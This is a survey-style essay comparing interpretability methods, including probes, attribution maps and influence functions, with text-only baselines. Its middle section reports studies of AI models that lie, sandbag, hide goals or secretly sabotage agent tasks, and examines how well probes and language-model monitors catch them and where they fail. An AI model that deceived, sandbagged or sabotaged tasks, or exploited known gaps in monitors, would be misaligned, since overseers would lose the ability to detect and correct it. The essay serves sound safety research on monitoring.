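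A map and word associations may also not be mutually exclusive. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada et al., 2026) shows that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. The paper proves that this regularity arranges the months' word vectors in a circle, and finds the same shape in large language models. The circle persists even when every sentence in which two months appear together is removed. The paper proves that this robustness arises naturally if a hidden variable, which for months could be the time of year, controls the statistics. Word associations can thus contain a map because the world shaped the text. When static vectors match a probe, this is evidence that a deep network isn't needed to produce the map, but not that the network lacks one.

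Researchers can sometimes find such structure without activations. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used only the vectors that commercial embedding models output. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones, then ranked other texts along the resulting direction. This recovered much of the chronological order of US presidential speeches. Because the result is output-only, it doesn't show that word associations alone would be enough.

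### Game boards and the case from interventions

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs that they enclose in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could read the state of each square from the transformer's activations with 88–98% accuracy. The moves determine the board, so the probes can't reveal information that the moves don't contain, but they can show whether the model has computed the flips.

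Garg's baseline records who placed each Othello disc and never flips any. It gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe that labels squares black, white or empty gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, Garg's linear probe reached 99%, against 81% for the baseline. The claim that the model tracks flips therefore holds up against a strong text baseline, but only with labels that suit the way the model represents the board.

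Some defenders of world-model claims rely on interventions instead of decoding accuracy, and Barenholtz agrees that results from static vectors can't rebut that kind of evidence. In the Othello experiment, as described in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), researchers used a probe to read the board from the model's activations, then altered the activations until the probe decoded a board that differed in one square. If the model uses this information, it should then predict moves that are legal on the altered board, and it did. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), editing one layer had some effect and editing several worked better, perhaps because several layers build and use the board.

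Later work supports the result but complicates its interpretation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar board features, so the original finding is probably not specific to one network. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models that learned more than one version of the rules. A probe for one version could steer the model's predictions under another nearly as well as that version's own probe, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction in the activations affects predictions about the board, but the model may not use exactly that direction.

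The causal evidence for timelines is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of a single neuron in Llama-2-7B at various values while the model completed prompts that named a song, film or book and ended "was written in 19". Changing the activation could change the predicted decade in every case. This is good evidence that the neuron affects predictions about dates, but a model that had only learned to associate titles with decades could also have such a neuron. The Othello test is more demanding because the rules of the game determine which predictions should change after an edit. A comparable test for a map would shift a city's decoded position and check whether the model's answers about its neighbours, distances and time zone all changed to match.

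Claims about inner states raise the same difficulty. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in *The Pain Axis* (2026) that a direction in the activations of 25 language models separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences about fear, sadness or neutral events. Barenholtz got an AUROC of 0.85–0.88 with averaged word vectors, compared with 0.91–1.00 for the models. The word vectors did worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66–0.71), which every model could do. Adding the direction to the models' activations made them express worthlessness and failure. Static word vectors can't reproduce that effect, but a direction that only makes words such as "hurt" and "shame" more likely might produce it.

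## Do probes for deception, risk and error detect more than the text shows?

Safety researchers want probes that detect when a model is lying, helping with something dangerous or getting an answer wrong. Many published probes do this far better than chance, but in many of the comparisons a method that uses only text or output probabilities does about as well. The best-supported advantage of probes is that they take almost no compute to run.

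### Text that gives the behaviour away

The easiest way to get training examples for a lie probe is to tell a model to lie. The instruction is then part of the model's input. If the model also writes out its reasoning, it may say there that it is lying. A probe that detects the instruction or the admission will do well on the researcher's test data but may fail on a model that lies unprompted and never mentions it.

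In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval measured how much probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one could) depend on such text. When they filtered out the tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the written reasoning, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. This filtering is already standard practice in tests of monitors that read a model's output, so a probe tested without it has more information than the monitor it is compared with.

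They also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without mentioning it. Bias probes scored 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. Sandbagging probes scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

Withholding text from a probe is harder than withholding it from a reader. If the researcher leaves the instruction in the prompt and ignores the activations at those tokens, attention has already copied information from them into later activations. Deleting the instruction before the model runs avoids this, but then the model is no longer following the instruction when it produces the activations. Model organisms avoid both problems because they need no instruction, but a probe score near chance on them has two possible explanations. The probe may have needed the text, or the training may have produced a model that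 gives wrong answers by reflex, with no awareness of sandbagging for a probe to detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Probes can also rely on individual words that predict the label. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious prompts and found that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. Chance is 0.5, and a score below 0.10 means that in over 90% of pairs of one harmless and one malicious prompt, the probe rated the harmless one as more malicious. The edited prompts therefore still differed systematically, but the probe interpreted the difference backwards. This shows that the probe depended on the removed words, though the activations may still contain other information about intent. Probes can rely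 on format as well. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes for whether a model recognises a test respond mostly to the layout of benchmark questions.

### Risky conversations at a millionth of the cost

McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o labelled each conversation by reading it, so the labels are judgements about the text. A probe can't have information about such a label that the text lacks, so a good enough reader could match it on every conversation. The case for the probes therefore depends on how accurate they are and how much compute they use.

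The training data was about 8,000 synthetic messages, many of them in matched pairs. In one pair, the first message asks how a coastal town can gather evidence against a chemical plant dumping waste, and the second asks how a teacher can revive interest in a school composting project. A classifier using only word counts correctly labelled 88.9% of the training data, helped by words such as "crisis" and "whiskers", and the researchers removed messages containing the most revealing words. They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and social media posts. A word-count classifier did far worse than the probe on these datasets, so the probe had learned something that transfers better than vocabulary.

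Language models were harder for the probes to outperform. The table compares a probe on each model's activations with the same model prompted to judge the conversation. For two of the models, the paper gives two different averages for prompting.

| Model | Probe (mean AUROC) | Prompted model (mean AUROC) | Operations per token when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 or 0.916 | 16 billion |
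| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 | 55 billion |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 or 0.970 | 140 billion |

Asking the largest model to judge a conversation works better than using a probe on its activations, whichever average is right. The difference is larger when false alarms must be rare. If only 1% of harmless conversations may trigger an alarm, the best probe catches 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model catches 55%.

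Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion operations per token. The probe on that model multiplies each 8,192-number activation vector by two learned vectors, which McKenzie and colleagues count as 16,384 operations per token. That is about a millionth of what the 8-billion-parameter monitor needs and about an eight-millionth of what the largest monitor needs. An outside monitor without access to the chatbot's activations would lose this advantage, because it would have to run its own model.

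A probe can also select conversations for a language model to judge. Judging every conversation with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave no better results than judging only the 40% on which the probe was least certain. Averaging the probe's and the language model's scores helped even when the language model was worse than the probe, so the two must make different mistakes. But two text classifiers can also make different mistakes, so the probe need not have information beyond the text.

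In one experiment, the probes overtook the best prompted model after the researchers trained them on some examples from the same sources as the test datasets. As few as 32 examples gave a clear improvement. But the researchers did not train the language models on the same examples, so the probes may have done better because of the extra training.

### Lies and sabotage

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so here a probe could in principle detect something that no reader of the transcript can. Several later studies have tested a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2025. Cooney and colleagues describe how it works:

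1. Take a set of factual statements, and pair them with system prompts that call for either honesty or deception.
2. Cut the last five words off each statement, and record the activations at the last five remaining tokens.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from those activations.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over the answer's tokens, and flag it if the average exceeds a threshold that about 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

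A rule that reads the system prompt could separate the training examples perfectly, so the probe is only interesting if it also works on lies the model tells for other reasons.

The original paper reported that the probe catches at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of averages for whole answers. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-play conversations fell from 96% to 73.2%.

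They then compared several detectors on their prompted lies about trivia and on lies by models they had trained to hide a trait, such as fabricating citations. One detector, a black-box baseline, asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and uses only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Another, a new probe, uses activations from the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The table gives medians.

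| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions (black-box) | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the detection rates for lies and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, the black-box baseline matched the Goldowsky-Dill probe. On trained lies, the probes ranked answers better than the baseline, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe's threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. A language model that read the target's written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

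Von Klinski and colleagues also found that the probe's score depends heavily on the test. A version trained on role-play scored between 0.39 and 0.94 across five tests, and one built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?" scored between 0.00 and 0.96.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to fix this with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Their probes can combine information from six layers and many tokens. To test an answer, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores when the model replies "Yes" and when it replies "No".

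One test used AI agents that carry out an ordinary computer task while secretly pursuing a second, unrequested one. In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest language model reading the agent's actions. In a second set, BashArena, they reached 98.0% and 97.6%. The difference was much larger when false alarms were limited to 1%. On the largest Qwen agent, one probe's detection rate for steps after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

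The language-model monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The agent had been instructed to pursue the secret second task, so its activations could reflect text that the monitors lacked. Detecting the instruction alone can't explain the probes' lead, because the steps that the agent took after reading it but before starting the sabotage count as harmless, and a probe that detected only the instruction would have wrongly flagged them. But information about the secret task would also make the first step towards it easier to recognise. Giving one of the monitors the full prompt would show how much of the probes' lead comes from this information.

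Other tests involved introspective lies, which a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. Eight model organisms denied having a hidden goal, and the probe had to distinguish these denials from the same model's honest denials of goals it did not have. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. The lowest score was 63%, for a model trained to underperform at maths, but this rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example.

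The self-report baseline, which compares the model's own probabilities of "No" and "Yes", did just as well as the probe, with a median AUROC over the eight models of 91.3% against 90.8%. The models denied the goal in their answers, but it could be detected from their output probabilities. Probes may therefore be unnecessary for this task if an auditor can ask further questions and see the probabilities. The probes were more useful on sabotage, where the best one for each agent caught more of the harmful steps than the same kind of self-report.

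How far self-reports can be trusted also depends on the model. When Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B whether it had a hidden objective, it answered yes, although it had not been trained to have one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Chinese models on 90 politically sensitive questions. All four of their probe designs reached at least 98% on every model except the smallest. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers by reading them, so a text reader from another developer could already identify these falsehoods. The probes would help an overseer whose only available models had the same censorship.

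### Predicting behaviour from a reasoning trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the main ways to monitor them. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks designed for cases where reading the reasoning is not enough. They compared three kinds of probe with a word-count classifier and with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning either with or without labelled examples. They also tested every method on a different kind of problem from the one it was trained or tuned on. For most tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it gets right, so guessing gives 0.25.

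In one task, the methods predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. To get reliable labels, the researchers sampled 50 continuations from each point and kept only points where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the lengths of the traces, since longer ones are more likely to be near their end. Every probe reached an AUROC above 0.90 on the new kind of problem. GPT-5.2 predicted that the reasoning would end in 67–100% of cases, depending on the version of the monitor, but the true figure was 50%. The word-count classifier also beat GPT-5.2, which shows that the text contained a signal a classifier could learn from training examples. The probes' lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore not clear evidence of an advantage for activations.

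A task about hints gives better evidence that activations reveal more than the text. The prompt says a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, B. The methods must judge from the reasoning whether the model deferred to the professor or would have chosen B anyway. The hint is always correct, so checking the answer doesn't help. On familiar kinds of question, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and a linear probe 0.66. On questions about everyday physics, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46 and word counts to 0.40, but a probe that combines activations from the whole trace scored 0.67.

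Elsewhere the probes' lead was smaller or had a simpler explanation:

- **Self-deletion.** Gemma 3 27B had a command for deleting itself, and a user kept telling it that its answers were wrong. Two of the probes were best at predicting when it would use the command. But the probes and the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave a confidence score had similar AUROCs, so the difference came mostly from where each method set its threshold.
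- **Deferring to the user.** The methods had to detect when a model had changed its moral judgement to suit the user. A linear probe scored 0.81 and GPT-5.2 0.83, and both fell to about chance when the task changed to detecting sarcasm. A baseline that measures only how undecided the model is between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task.
- **Stated confidence.** No method scored above 0.48 at predicting whether a trace would raise or lower the confidence that the model later reported, and all of them were near chance on new problems.

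A later version of the work, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, added human reviewers and an AI agent with interpretability tools. Humans and carefully prompted language models often did no better than chance, and no single method was best across the tasks. A combination of all the methods, chosen using only the familiar problems, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

Probes did better in a study by Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, which sometimes refuse and sometimes comply, and tried to predict from the request and the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. The reasoning doesn't always match the response. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, and then answered it.

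The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of each sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. The text readers were seven computer science students, GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller language model trained on the same labels (ModernBERT), and classifiers that detect harmful text. F1, the measure in the table, combines the share of safe responses that a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are right.

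| Test set | Probe (F1) | Best text reader (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 (GPT-4.1-nano) |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 (harmful-text classifier) |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 (ModernBERT) |

These scores are for one model with 7 billion parameters. The probe also had the best F1 on the four other models, and it beat GPT-4.1 and the students on a sample of 60 cases. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none. In interviews, they said they had focused on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

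On two of the five models, however, the probe's lead disappears when performance is measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. By that measure, a harmful-text classifier scored 53.2 to the probe's 52.7 on one model and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other. The harmful-text classifiers also measure something different from what the probe predicts, since reasoning can discuss harmful things and still end in a refusal. ModernBERT was the only text-based method trained on the full set of labels, and Chan and colleagues did not fine-tune a large language model. Their result shows that, with the methods they tried, what the model does next is easier to predict from its activations than from its reasoning, but a stronger trained text model might match the probe.

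Some of the probe's success also comes from the request. In a test of how early prediction is possible, the probe's F1 was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, and it rose to 75–80 by the end. An input-only classifier trained on the requests would show how much of that early score comes from their wording.

The difference between text and activations in reasoning models can also change with training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeated this kind of test on a model trained to make its reasoning more informative to monitors. Safety became easier to predict on all three test sets, both for language models reading the text and for a probe on the activations.

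Knowing the outcome early can be useful even if the text would eventually reveal it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to detect when a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The black-box alternative, which Ivanova and colleagues used to measure indecision, is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer. This requires generating extra text each time.

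### Predicting wrong answers

A probe that predicts a model's errors may have detected the model's uncertainty, or it may only have learned which questions are hard. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes several ways to predict errors from the question alone. If a model makes more mistakes about history, a probe can do well by recognising history questions. It will then predict an error on a question about Lincoln even when the model knows the answer. Badly written questions create another shortcut. "What color do you like?" has no single correct answer, so most reasonable replies won't match the answer key, and a probe can predict this just by detecting that the question is vague.

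The simplest control is a text classifier trained on the questions. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a stricter control, in which a second model reads the same question and a probe on the second model's activations predicts whether the first model will be right. Those activations can reflect the question's topic and difficulty, but not whether the first model recalled the answer. If the two models are about equally capable, and a probe on the first model's own activations predicts better, this suggests that those activations contain privileged information. The test is most sensitive on questions that only one of the models gets right, because when both succeed or both fail, a signal about the second model's own knowledge also predicts the first model's result.

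Probes can also use the wording of the answer as a shortcut. Some probes are supposed to check whether retrieved documents support an answer, which requires comparing the two. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* tested how well such probes do with the answer alone. On long financial documents, a probe with access to everything scored 0.97 (area under the precision–recall curve), and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of its improvement over the baseline. On a set of false answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, probes given only the answer did almost as well as those given everything, probably because they had learned what made-up answers tend to look like. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the true and false answers, and adding the question gave a modest but consistent improvement.

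Baselines that use a model's confidence can be very weak or strong, depending on how researchers measure it. *Grad Detect* (2026) asked models whether they could answer trivia questions correctly. They said "yes" about 78% of the time whether or not they answered correctly, so these replies were only 49–54% accurate as predictions. The paper's method, which uses gradients, reached 75.0% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But a yes-or-no reply discards most of the information in the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when its answer is right and 70% when it is wrong. It would usually say "yes" in both cases, but the probabilities would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

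*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to a stronger baseline that combines output-side measures. In one task, correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. The activations predicted errors very well on their own, but adding them to the baseline raised AUROC by only 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. Knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so there was little left to add. On multiple-choice questions, the activations did worse on their own but added more, 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Ranking the two tasks by the probe's own accuracy would therefore reverse their order by how much the activations added. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's gain on multiple choice was reliably larger than 0.02, the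 study's stricter standard.

Activations may add more before the model has stated an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. A probe read activations from the first 48 tokens of each response and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. In the main comparison, which used the 412 responses that had not given an answer within those tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Simple surface features scored 0.515, and a word-count classifier on the same text scored 0.641. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so these figures are imprecise, and the probe's lead over word counts could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.21.

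A fine-tuned language model was a stronger text baseline than word counts, and the activations did not beat every text baseline across different questions. The activations still contained a signal when the paper compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Question difficulty can't explain that signal, because both answers are to the same question.

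## Do attribution maps depend on the model or only on the input?

Attribution maps display a score for each pixel or word. Usually nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers long judged the maps by whether they looked sensible. A map that outlines the bird in a photo looks sensible, but a program without access to the model can outline the bird too. Attribution to training data has a similar problem, because a keyword search may find the documents behind an answer without using the model.

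### Gradients and occlusion

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, and a model computes f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ = 8. *Gradient saliency* measures how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The scores are 3 and 1, so the first pixel ranks higher. *Occlusion* sets a pixel to zero and measures how far the output falls. The scores are 3 and 5, so the second pixel ranks higher. Both methods describe the model correctly, but they measure different effects. In a linear model like this one, occlusion gives the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, and so does integrated gradients with a black reference image.

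If we replace the weights with random ones, say 1 and −2, the gradients become 1 and −2 and the occlusion scores become 1 and −10. A map that ignores the sign of the occlusion scores still highlights the second pixel, because that pixel is bright. A black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore stand out in such a map even if the model has learned nothing.

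### Random weights, random labels and edges

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the untrained-network control to image classifiers one layer at a time. They gave the last layer random weights and recomputed the map, then repeated this for each layer below until the whole network was random. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as the layers are randomized.

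Maps of plain gradients changed when the model's weights were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomized, and the sizes of the scores still correlated with the originals. When signs were included, however, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The bright pixel in the example above likewise kept a large score but changed sign.

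In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned no real connection between images and labels that a map could show. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape.

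Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector is an input-only baseline because it uses neither the model nor any training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. They explained part of the similarity using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes. This happens whether the filters are random or learned.

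### When similar maps can be correct

An attribution map that resembles the image's edges may still depend on the model, because the model may rely on edges. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes a similar argument about whole objects. If an image contains only a digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit, since nothing else is there. The two maps would then match even if the method explains both networks perfectly.

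They therefore designed tasks with a known correct map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, the label depended on only one of two photos placed side by side, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The trained network's map marked only the espresso, while an untrained network's map marked both photos. Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on the model. But Yona and Greenfeld mostly compared example maps by eye, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

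Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how the test measures change. A map of random noise looks different every time, so it gets the best possible score while containing no information about the model. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which may explain part of their success. The paper also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to grass, the upper layers can't make the output depend on it. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, the scores for 1,000 classes stayed correlated after one layer was randomised. When randomisation has little effect on the network, a faithful map should change little as well.

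That last point explains why maps are similar when part of the network is random, but not when all of it is. For a fully random network, Yona and Greenfeld offer a better defence of guided backpropagation, which is that the object may dominate any reasonable map of the image. The test therefore works best on images that contain several objects. It is still in use. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports two correlation measures as well as example maps.

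### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and check whether the classifier gets worse. But the classifier may fail because it was not trained on images with holes in them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found that removing a random 90% of pixels cut a trained network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

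The remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test replaces the pixels ranked highest by an attribution map with the average colour in both the training and the test images, then trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A good map should cause a large fall in accuracy. The two baselines were a random ranking and an edge filter. The table gives the results on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
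|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than both baselines. Hooker and colleagues report the same pattern on photos of birds and food, and at every level of removal, although their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of the random baseline when they removed only 10% of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, usually did not help either. The two successful methods also use noisy copies, but they average the squared scores (SmoothGrad-Squared) or take the variance of the scores (VarGrad).

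Part of the failure comes from how the test treats signs. A pixel with a large negative score counts as the least important, even if it strongly affects the output. Squaring the scores before ranking them put all three basic methods slightly ahead of random. Redundancy may also contribute. If neighbouring pixels contain the same information, a new network can learn from those that remain, so a map can correctly identify what the old network used and still score badly on the test.

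VarGrad's success is also less clear than it looks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing a random 90% of each bird photo, neither of which uses the model. Accuracy was 62.0% after removing scattered pixels but only 5.3% after removing a single rectangle. Blurring a map before the test improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although by the data-processing inequality a blur can't add information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seem to remove whole objects. The two methods may do so because they identify what the network uses, but scattered random pixels are too weak a baseline to show this. Random patches as smooth as the maps would be a fairer baseline.

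Tests without retraining also have a problem, because their results depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods and found that the order changed substantially with the replacement. They proved that this happens even in linear models, where occlusion and integrated gradients give the best possible ranking of the pixels if removed pixels are set to zero, but plain gradients do if random noise is added instead. In the two-pixel model, this is because setting the second pixel to zero changes the output more than setting the first to zero, but adding a fixed amount to the first changes it more than adding that amount to the second.

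### Words and planted shortcuts

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran similar tests on models that classify reviews, headlines and biographies. Each model was a pretrained language encoder with new classification layers on top. They trained two copies that differed only in the random starting weights of those top layers. A third copy had random top layers and no training on the task. For each pair of copies, they listed the 25% of tokens with the highest scores in each copy and measured the overlap, defined as the tokens on both lists as a share of the tokens on either. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

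| Method | Two trained copies (%) | Trained and untrained copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For the gradient methods, learning the task made little difference to which words scored highest, so a user can't take such a map as evidence of what the model learned about, say, film reviews. The maps may still depend on the model, because the "untrained" copy kept its pretrained encoder, which could account for much of the overlap. The maps from two trained copies that gave the same answer also differed on many of the important words.

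SHAP was the exception. The version in this study is a black-box method that hides parts of the text and measures how the output changes. It also did best when Zafar and colleagues deleted tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. On IMDB film reviews, this took 10–19% of the tokens with SHAP, 39–47% with integrated gradients and 58–66% with a random order. The measure suits SHAP, since both work by removing tokens.

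All the methods also beat a random order on the untrained copy. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, but an untrained copy still performs a computation, and a good method should be able to explain that computation. The result is a problem for the measure, because a good score doesn't show that a map reflects anything the model learned from the task.

A stricter test uses data for which the correct attribution is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added examples to three text datasets in which invented tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. Models trained on this data classified at least 99.7% of new examples containing these tokens correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%.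 The models trained on the added examples must therefore have used the invented tokens, so a faithful map should rank those tokens first.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
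| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME (black-box) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Random | not reported | 0.00–0.10 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. On BERT, gradients, a white-box method, clearly beat LIME on the harder shortcuts, but the advantage depended on how each word's score was calculated. A gradient has one number for each dimension of a word's embedding, and researchers have to reduce these to a single score. Taking the vector's length worked very well, but taking the mean, as some earlier studies had done, found fewer than half of the planted tokens. On the LSTM, LIME was usually better than either version.

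The random baseline is weak in this test too. The planted tokens never occur in ordinary text, so an input-only rule that flags the rarest tokens would find them. Comparing the maps with those of a model trained on the original data would show how much of each score comes from the tokens' rarity. Building the shortcuts from common words would avoid the problem.

### Which training documents produced an answer?

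Some attribution methods score training documents instead of words. To find a document's effect exactly, a researcher would have to train the model again without it. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from gradients:

influence of document d on query q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the model's loss, and the gradients are with respect to its weights. The score is high if learning from the document would move the weights in a direction that also reduces the loss on the query. H describes the curvature of the loss and is far too large to compute for a language model, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

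The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword search that uses only text. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which BM25 outperformed influence methods. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), it found the documents behind newly taught facts better than both an influence method and a search by embedding similarity. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), it was better than TrackStar, an influence method, at finding text that states a fact.

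These tests favour keyword search, because a document that states a fact usually shares words with a question about it. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed this advantage by corrupting the training labels in a consistent way, which broke the overlap in wording. Influence methods then beat both BM25 and a search that compares the model's representations.

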